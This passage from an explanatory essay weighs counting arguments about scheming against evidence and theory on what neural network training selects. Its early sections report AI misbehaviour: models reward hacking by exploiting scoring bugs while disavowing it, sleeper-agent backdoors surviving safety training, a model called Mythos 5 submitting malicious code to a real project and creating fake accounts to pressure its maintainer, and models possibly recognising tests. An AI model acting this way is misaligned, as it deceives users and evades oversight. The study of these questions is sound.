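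By the end, the participants disagreed less about AI than about the explanation. Davis didn't claim that anyone knows how to specify human values. He thought current language models were fairly safe, much as text from the internet is, because they mostly produce more of it. He expected the danger to grow as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and on data that AIs generate too fast for people to check. A mistake in the rewards would then reliably teach the wrong behaviour. This argument is about which behaviour the rewards favour, and it would be just as worrying if only one function fitted them.

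### What tests of actual models have found

Hubinger also prefers experiments to theory on this subject. He points to the *Sleeper Agents* study, in which he and colleagues trained language models to behave badly in response to a trigger. Later safety training removed the hidden behaviour from small models but not from large ones, and the large models kept reasoning deceptively while giving acceptable answers. A critic replied that the researchers had put the behaviour there themselves. The experiment is evidence that scheming could survive training once it exists, but it can't show how often training would produce it.

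Models also misbehave when their developers didn't set out to make them do so. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task. It found that the models showed awareness that users didn't want this and disavowed cheating when asked.

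In a more serious case in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. The model was supposed to retrieve information from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no harm.

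*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) adds that the model never used incorrect justifications to treat a simulated target as real.

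Anthropic ran its own replays, all starting from a particular point in the original transcript. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Because of that starting point, 83 per cent isn't the rate at which the model attacks people in general.

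Gray Swan, an AI security startup, publishes more systematic comparisons in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports cheating rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest, and 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) gives much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9 per cent) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 per cent).

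Neither side's count predicted these rates. Hubinger's formula compares schemers with aligned models, and it gives no figure without values for a, l and f. Belrose and Pope's 0.1 per cent was an estimate for scheming, so a model that cheats in 62.8 per cent of runs doesn't refute it. A count over all the programs that fit some training data doesn't obviously explain why one developer's model cheats nearly 80 times as often as another's. Differences in how the developers trained their models are a more plausible explanation. TechRadar reports that Gray Swan itself says models often learn to cheat in training, because a shortcut that satisfies the check can also earn the reward.

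By Carlsmith's definition, most of this behaviour isn't scheming. A schemer behaves well under observation to gain an opportunity later, but the cheating models behaved badly during the tests, usually to finish the task or raise the score. They look more like Carlsmith's reward seekers or misgeneralised models. Mythos 5 did deceive someone, but it did so to complete its assigned exercise, and nothing in the published findings points to a further goal. Anthropic attributes several such incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* (2026).

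These cases still fit poorly with Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way people want, since a model that knows its users would object and cheats anyway has not generalised that way. Their view that an AI's goals are patterns in its trained behaviour fits the evidence better, because training that rewards passing a check should produce models that try to pass checks. The cases also support the commenter who said that Hubinger's comparison omits objectives that are neither aligned nor deceptive in his sense.

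Tests aimed more directly at scheming have found less. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four advanced models the role of coding assistant inside an AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed case of sabotage. This is only weak evidence against scheming, because a schemer would try to avoid detection. If all four models were schemers and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being detected, all four would still pass about 66 per cent of the time.

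Improvements in test results are ambiguous for the same reason. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers replayed the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised that they were being tested. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare how the models behave in tests with how they behave in situations they take to be real. Even a model that behaves better because it recognises a test isn't necessarily a schemer, since it may have no long-term goal.

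## Does a trained neural network resemble a random program that fits the data?

A trained neural network only partly resembles a random program that fits its training data. If researchers draw networks at random until one fits the data, that network does much better than chance on new data, as a randomly drawn program would. But gradient descent usually finds better networks than random drawing, and it fails to find some rules that are very easy to write down. The arguments of the last two sections rely on counts of programs or parameter settings, which are evidence about a trained system only to the extent that training resembles a random draw.

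### The volume hypothesis

In a talk, Lucius Bushnaq treated a network's parameters as the equivalent of a program's bits. A simple function leaves many parameters free to vary, so it takes up exponentially more of the parameter space than a complicated one, and a uniform prior over parameters therefore favours simple functions. Bushnaq's argument requires that the network can passably imitate a universal machine with limited computing power. If training also finds each function that fits the data with probability roughly proportional to its volume in parameter space, then training a large network is, as Bushnaq and colleagues put it, a "cheap bargain bin approximation" of Solomonoff's predictor.

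The part about training is known among neural network researchers as the volume hypothesis. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish a strong version from a weaker one. In the strong version, training draws parameters from the Bayesian posterior, so the chance of ending at particular parameters depends only on their prior probability and their loss (the measure of error that training reduces). They think this is probably false for real networks. Gradient descent with suitable random noise added would eventually satisfy the strong version, but would take unrealistically long.

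Their weaker claim is that the chance of training ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of the basin around it, even if training favours some points within the region over others. A basin is a region of parameter space from which training leads to the same low-loss solutions. If so, the architecture makes simple functions common, and training only has to select basins in proportion to their prior probability.

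The weaker version is easier to believe, but it also implies less. Engineers draw the starting parameters from the prior, so if training moved straight downhill, the chance of ending in a basin's low-loss region would equal the basin's prior probability almost by definition. However, a large basin can lead to a small region of solutions. Training could therefore reach each basin in proportion to its prior probability and still not usually find the function with the largest share of the parameter settings that fit the data.

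### Measuring volume with singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures how much parameter volume a solution occupies. Near a solution, the volume of parameter settings with loss at most c above the minimum shrinks roughly like c^λ as c approaches zero. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and a lower λ means a simpler solution.

Suppose a model has a single parameter w, with its best value at 0. If the loss is w^2, the settings with loss below c lie between -√c and √c, so their volume is 2c^(1/2) and the exponent λ is 1/2. If the loss is w^4, the volume is 2c^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. For c = 10^-8, the volumes are 0.0002 and 0.02, so the flatter solution has 100 times the volume. With N parameters, λ is N/2 if the loss grows quadratically in every direction around the best setting, and redundant parameters lower it.

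According to *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), after n examples a Bayesian learner gives the region around a solution a weight of approximately e^(-nL) × n^-λ, where L is the solution's average loss per example. If two solutions fit equally well and their values of λ differ by 10, then after a million examples the simpler one, with the lower λ, has 10^60 times the weight. Each unit of λ is equivalent to log2 n bits, about 20 bits at a million examples, and each extra bit halves the weight, as it does for programs.

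A simpler solution can also outweigh a more accurate one until there are enough examples. If its λ is lower by 10 but its loss is higher by 0.001 per example, it has more weight until there are about 117,000 examples. The earlier program that combined a simple rule with a list of the rule's mistakes lost its advantage in the same way.

The connection to program length is partly rigorous. Bushnaq notes that Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge had already applied a version of the padding argument to noisy Turing machines to show that the learning coefficient is in a sense a lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity.

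But most of the theory describes the Bayesian posterior, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most probable parameters. They argue that the theory is still a useful guide, and their evidence includes a 2025 study in which Carroll and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in language models. Training first approached a general solution with a low estimated coefficient, then moved to one that memorised the training tasks and had a higher coefficient. A Bayesian learner similarly shifts towards more complex solutions as it gets more data. The similarity in order is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence to show that training finds each solution about as often as its volume predicts.

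Dmitry Vaintrob, one of Bushnaq's critics, doubts that λ measures the right thing in large networks. In a separate note, Vaintrob discusses a theory in which training finds a distribution over weights, and each unit's incoming weights look like a random draw from it. Under this theory, the network's outputs are approximately correct because the errors of many units average out, and the volume that matters doesn't lie in a basin around any special point. Vaintrob says experiments confirm the theory to a first approximation. If so, volume could still explain what networks learn, but researchers would have to measure it differently.

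### A theorem about small networks inside large ones

A network drawn at random from those that fit the data can be proved to generalise if a much smaller network could have produced the data. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, call the small network the teacher and the large one the student. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn student computes the same function as the teacher. With probability at least 1 - δ, a random student that fits N examples has an error rate below ε on new ones, provided that

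N > (-ln p + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

To see why, we can draw random students one at a time until one fits every example. A copy of the teacher always fits, and one should turn up within roughly 1/p draws, so the search rarely takes many more draws than that. A student with an error rate of at least ε fits all N examples with probability at most e^(-εN). Once εN is well above -ln p, a student this inaccurate is unlikely to fit them all by luck in roughly 1/p draws.

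It remains to show that p isn't too small. Buzaglo and colleagues assume that each parameter takes one of Q values, including zero, and that the prior is uniform over all combinations. To copy the teacher, the student needs the teacher's parameters in some of its units, and zeros in the connections that would let its other units interfere. The remaining parameters can take any value, like the unused bits of a fixed-length program.

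For example, suppose the teacher has 20 inputs, five hidden units and one output, and the student has 1,000 hidden units and therefore 22,001 parameters. Copying the teacher fixes 1,106 of them: the 105 that feed the five copied units, the 1,000 connections from hidden units to the output, and the output unit's bias. The other 20,895 can take any value. With Q = 4, p is at least 4^-1,106. The table gives the number of examples that guarantees an error rate below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The first and last rows use a standard bound.

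| What the guarantee counts | Parameters | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every parameter of the student | 22,001 | 610,000 |
| Parameters that must be fixed to copy the teacher | 1,106 | 31,000 |
| Every parameter of the teacher | 111 | 3,100 |

Most of the student's parameters can therefore take any value, but its size still matters. Each spare unit's connection to the output must be zero, which divides the lower bound on p by four. This bound therefore falls as width grows, much as a small circuit's share fell when random gates were added to it, whereas a short program's share of all programs stays the same as length grows. In deeper networks, each spare unit lowers the bound further because it must be disconnected from every copied unit in the next layer. Many practical networks give each unit a scaling parameter, and setting this and the unit's bias to zero switches the unit off with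 only two constraints.

The theorem makes fairly strict assumptions. The teacher must label every example correctly and have the same number of layers as the student, and the new examples must come from the same source as the training examples. Buzaglo and colleagues also prove a version for teachers that make mistakes, but the number of examples it needs grows with 1/ε^2.

They estimate how small the teacher would have to be for the theorem to explain results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The theorem guarantees ResNet18, a standard network, an error rate of 30 per cent only if there is a perfect teacher with an eighth as many channels in each layer, or about 241,000 parameters. For ResNet50 and an error rate of 25 per cent, the teacher must have a twentieth as many channels, or about 159,000 parameters. Nobody knows whether such teachers exist, and no network has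 reached zero test error even on handwritten digits.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) removes two of the restrictions. Real parameters vary almost continuously, so exact copies of a teacher have zero volume, and Madhow and Wang count near-copies instead. This works if small changes to the teacher's parameters change its output only slightly. For a teacher of width w and depth d inside a student of width W and depth D, the guaranteed error rate after n examples is roughly wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms and constants.

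Madhow and Wang also allow some labels to be wrong, though the student must still fit them all. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, the guaranteed error rate levels off at about W times that share, where W is the network's width. This guarantee is weak for wide networks. With a width of 100 and 1 per cent of labels wrong, it allows an error rate of 100 per cent. They also concede that drawing uniformly from the networks that fit is an unrealistic way to learn. They want to find out how much of generalisation comes from the architecture alone.

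### Drawing networks until one fits

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis randomly sampled the parameters of the network with seven binary inputs described earlier, and found a strong bias towards simple functions. This bias is in the prior, since the network wasn't trained. In the 2021 paper *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, Mingard and colleagues argued that gradient descent finds a given function with roughly the same probability as Bayesian inference would assign it after conditioning randomly initialised networks on the training data. They estimated the Bayesian probabilities with an approximation that treats networks as infinitely wide, so the agreement may not hold for practical networks.

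Chiang and colleagues avoided the approximation in 2023 by drawing complete sets of parameters until one fitted the training data, a procedure they called Guess and Check. They reported that the resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent to a similar loss. Guess and Check is only feasible with very little data. If each example has two possible labels, a random function fits 16 examples with probability 1/65,536 and 32 examples with probability about one in 4.3 billion.

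The result of the comparison depends on how gradient descent starts. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated it with 2,000 networks for each method. The networks were versions of LeNet, an early image-recognition design, and had to distinguish handwritten 0s from 7s given 16 training images.

| How they obtained a network that fits | Accuracy on new images |
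|---|---|
| Guess and Check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, starting parameters uniform between -1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, starting parameters at the usual scale | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues used the larger starting parameters. These give such extreme outputs that the loss is close to zero once the network gets every training image right, so gradient descent practically stops. At the usual scale, gradient descent keeps improving the network after that point. The scale doesn't affect Guess and Check, because in this type of network, multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same positive number doesn't change the classification.

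Guessing at random would give about 50 per cent, so the architecture alone accounts for about 33 of the 46 percentage points by which trained networks beat chance. This is good evidence that random parameters favour useful functions. The remaining 13 or so points are evidence against the strong volume hypothesis, because networks as good as the trained ones must be uncommon among those that fit the data. When Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from networks that Guess and Check had found, the networks' accuracy improved in almost every case.

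Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks, on digits and on small colour photographs, with up to 32 training images. Widening the layers improved the results of gradient descent but barely changed those of Guess and Check, so they attribute the benefit of width to training. Adding layers made the results of Guess and Check worse, and those of gradient descent worse or no better. They attribute this effect to the architecture, but caution that depth may help when there is more data.

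The probability that a random network fitted the data also stayed the same as they widened the network. In Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, the lower bound on the share of good networks falls with width. The settings differ, but this suggests that the proof greatly undercounts the good networks, because it includes only those whose spare units are switched off. Networks whose spare units do something harmless or help with the computation could also be good.

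Whether volume favours simple functions depends on the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that Chiang and colleagues' result holds with a different loss function but not in an architecture designed to have no preference for simplicity. Ordinary networks also have solutions that fit the data but generalise badly, though random sampling seldom finds them. The preference for simplicity comes from how the architecture maps parameters to functions, and someone has to choose that map, just as someone has to choose a programming language.

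### When random drawing provably fails

Random networks that fit the data can be no better than random networks drawn without using the data. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove this for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from fewer measurements than the table has entries. The learner represents the table as a product of several matrices, which correspond to the layers of a network.

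A missing entry can be predicted from the others only if the table has some regularity. Suppose the rows are (1, 2) and (2, ?). If the table has rank one, meaning that each row is a multiple of the other, the missing number must be 4. But when the layers are very wide, the entries of a randomly drawn table behave like independent draws from a bell curve, so selecting the tables whose first three entries are right gives no information about the fourth.

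Alexander and colleagues prove that as a network's width grows, the success rate of Guess and Check approaches that of a single blind draw. When the parameters are drawn from a bell curve, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√width. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent reconstructs the table in one of the cases covered, a network with two layers and no non-linear steps. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proof that random drawing can be worse than gradient descent.

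Depth has the opposite effect in this model. A product of many random matrices is almost always close to rank one. If the true table also has rank one, the chance that Guess and Check fails shrinks like 1/depth. This result seems less general than it sounds, because the theorem assumes that the true table is of the kind the architecture nearly always produces.

Their experiments agree with both theorems but are tiny. They use five-by-five tables, give the learner 15 measurements, and run eight trials for each combination of width and method. Gradient descent did well at every width for the types of network that the theorems cover.

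Buzaglo and colleagues' guarantee is compatible with this result because it requires more examples as the student gets wider, whereas Alexander and colleagues keep the data fixed. The way the table is represented may also exaggerate the harm from width. Each column is a separate input that shares nothing with the others, whereas two photographs of the digit 7 overlap, and a wide random network tends to treat overlapping inputs similarly. That could explain why width didn't harm Guess and Check in Peleg and Hein's experiments. The papers also disagree about depth, and Alexander and colleagues think confounding factors in the image experiments may explain the disagreement.

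Kaarel, the other critic in the discussion of Bushnaq's talk, gives the related example of an infinitely wide network with random parameters, which makes predictions by comparing new inputs with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. For functions of bits, Kaarel calculates that this resembles fitting a polynomial and is quite unlike conditioning a prior that favours small circuits. Kaarel suspects this is because such a network never learns intermediate variables, the partial results that later steps of a circuit build on. The calculation was loose, and Kaarel warns that it could be wrong.

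If it is right, gradient descent could match the Bayesian learner as closely as Mingard and colleagues found without either learner resembling a draw of random programs, because their Bayesian probabilities came from the same infinite-width approximation.

Kaarel also argues, more broadly, that the success of trained networks is little evidence about how well Bayesian ones would do, because conditioning random parameters on data is very different from gradient descent. Practical methods meant to sample from the posterior may not help to settle the question, because they might move to the nearest good solution and stay there, which is more like ordinary training. Kaarel sees no good reason yet to think that Bayesian networks generalise as well as trained ones, but doesn't claim that they generalise badly.

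### The volume around a trained language model

Guess and Check would never find a language model, but researchers can train one and then estimate its probability under the prior. Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained parameters and move in a random direction until the model's predictions have changed by a set amount. They repeat this for many directions and use the distances to calculate the volume of the surrounding region.

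The calculation is difficult because in N dimensions, volume depends on the Nth power of distance. With 31 million parameters, a direction that reaches 1 per cent further counts about 10^134,000 times as much. A random sample will therefore almost certainly miss the few directions that contribute most to the volume, and a simple average is millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often, using information that the training procedure already records.

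One estimate is that randomly drawing the starting parameters of Pythia 31M, a small language model, would give nearly the same predictions as the trained model about once in 10^360,000,000 attempts. That is equivalent to 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 per parameter, while computers commonly store a parameter in 32 bits or fewer. The figure may be this high because the method still underestimates the probability, or because training moves many parameters to values that were very improbable at the start.

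Such a small probability isn't evidence against the volume hypothesis, because nearly all random settings produce gibberish and the hypothesis compares only settings that fit the data. The relevant test is whether, among networks with low training loss, the ones that generalise well have more volume around them. Scherlis and Belrose predicted that they would, and found that networks that had overfitted and generalised badly occupied smaller regions. They also found that the volume around a language model shrinks during training, as expected if the model is learning something more complex.

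These findings support the part of the hypothesis about architecture, but they leave two gaps. Even if each bad region is smaller, there could be so many of them that bad networks take up most of the volume, just as complex outputs can together be more probable than simple ones. Comparing volumes also doesn't show how often training lands in each region. Measuring that would require training many networks and counting how many end up in each region.

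Pythia 31M, by far the largest network for which any of these studies reports a volume, is tiny by current standards. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over 5,000 times as many. The experiments with Guess and Check used tables of 25 numbers, or image classifiers that had to fit at most a few dozen examples. None of these studies tested a system with long-term goals, so they are relevant to the dispute about scheming only because they address the general question of how training selects among solutions.

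### Are networks a kind of programming language?

Even if training did draw from the posterior, a prior over parameters might not resemble a prior over programs. Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT*, a follow-up to Bushnaq's talk, makes part of the comparison precise by bounding the error of a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over a network's parameters. If a share 2^-C of the parameter space gives outputs within a tolerance t of those of any given parameter setting on every possible input, then over n predictions the learner's total error in bits is at most that setting's total error plus C + nt.

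The proof is the same as for Solomonoff's bound, with volume in place of the number of padded copies. If the matching settings occupy 2^-5,000 of the space, the learner loses at most 5,000 bits in total by not knowing the good setting in advance, apart from the tolerance. Unlike the theorems about teachers and students, this result doesn't require later inputs to resemble earlier ones. But the settings have to match on all inputs, including unusual ones, which makes C larger. The learner must also receive the correct answer after every prediction, so the bound doesn't cover a network that developers train once and then leave unchanged.

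Goodfire then asks whether one can switch between programs and networks with a fixed overhead, as one can between two universal machines. This seems plausible in one direction, because a program with enough time and memory can simulate any network. The other direction probably fails in general, because a family of polynomials also counts as a "network" under the proof's definition, and there is no reason for random polynomials to behave like random programs.

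Some architectures can simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory, including transformers that write out intermediate steps. The follow-up's author expected this ability to be enough, but proving it was harder than anticipated, and the question remained open. A machine can run every program without giving simple programs a large share of the draws, as with the optimal machine without repeated outputs described earlier.

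### Short rules that training can't find

Vaintrob's main objection is that gradient descent can miss a simple solution no matter how much volume it has. The standard example is parity, where the input might have 50 bits and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some hidden subset are 1. Naming the subset takes only 50 bits, since there are 2^50 possibilities.

Each random example rules out about half of the wrong subsets, so after 100 examples the expected number of wrong subsets that still fit is 2^-50. A subset drawn uniformly from those that fit would therefore almost certainly be the right one. Linear algebra can also find it quickly.

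Gradient descent works by following small improvements, and parity has none to follow. If the hidden subset has 20 bits, a rule that uses 19 of them agrees with the correct labels on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a rule that uses none, so the error rate doesn't show that the first rule is nearly right. The search problems that gave programs no partial credit were hard for the same reason.

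Vaintrob describes the failure as provable, in a certain sense, and concludes from it that training prefers efficient solutions only among those it can reach by small changes from what it has already learned. A path of gradual improvements must lead from a typical starting point to the final network, and Vaintrob argues that in realistic cases no such path leads to the solution a true Bayesian would prefer. A network might still learn parity by a longer route. For example, if it had already learned concepts of language and logic, it could work out the hidden subset, but its solution would be more elaborate than the one the prior favours.

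How much this matters depends on how many useful rules are like parity. Kaarel thinks many are. Evolution, another local search, has rarely produced wheels, and Kaarel doubts that gradient descent could directly find most mathematical concepts, even though they are useful for prediction. Bushnaq replies that a system that learns by small steps can still end up far from where it started, because it also learns rules about what to think about next. These may be crude habits at first, but they could eventually include formal logic.

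However, Bushnaq concedes Vaintrob's central point that what networks learn depends heavily on what gradient descent can find. Bushnaq says the slides gave a simplified "0-th order toy story" for a small audience. The dependence on gradient descent limits what one can infer from counting programs, because training may be unable to find a goal or rule that takes few bits to describe, even if it is common among random programs that fit the data.

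Vaintrob and Kaarel also suggest another way networks might resemble random programs. Their example is networks that learn group operations, which are arithmetic-like rules such as addition on a clock face. Vaintrob thought it plausible that such a network contains many small circuits that each compute a crude version of the operation, and that training in effect draws these circuits from some prior. Each circuit would be only slightly better than chance, but the network would add up their outputs. If 10,001 independent circuits each gave the right answer to a yes-or-no question 51 per cent of the time, a majority vote would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

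On this account, a trained network resembles Solomonoff's predictor, which combines the forecasts of all the programs that fit the data, more than it resembles a single program drawn from them. Unlike Solomonoff's programs, each of the network's circuits makes many mistakes and would not fit the data alone. Kaarel also expects that the circuits aren't independent, because training would tend to select ones that compensate for one another's mistakes.
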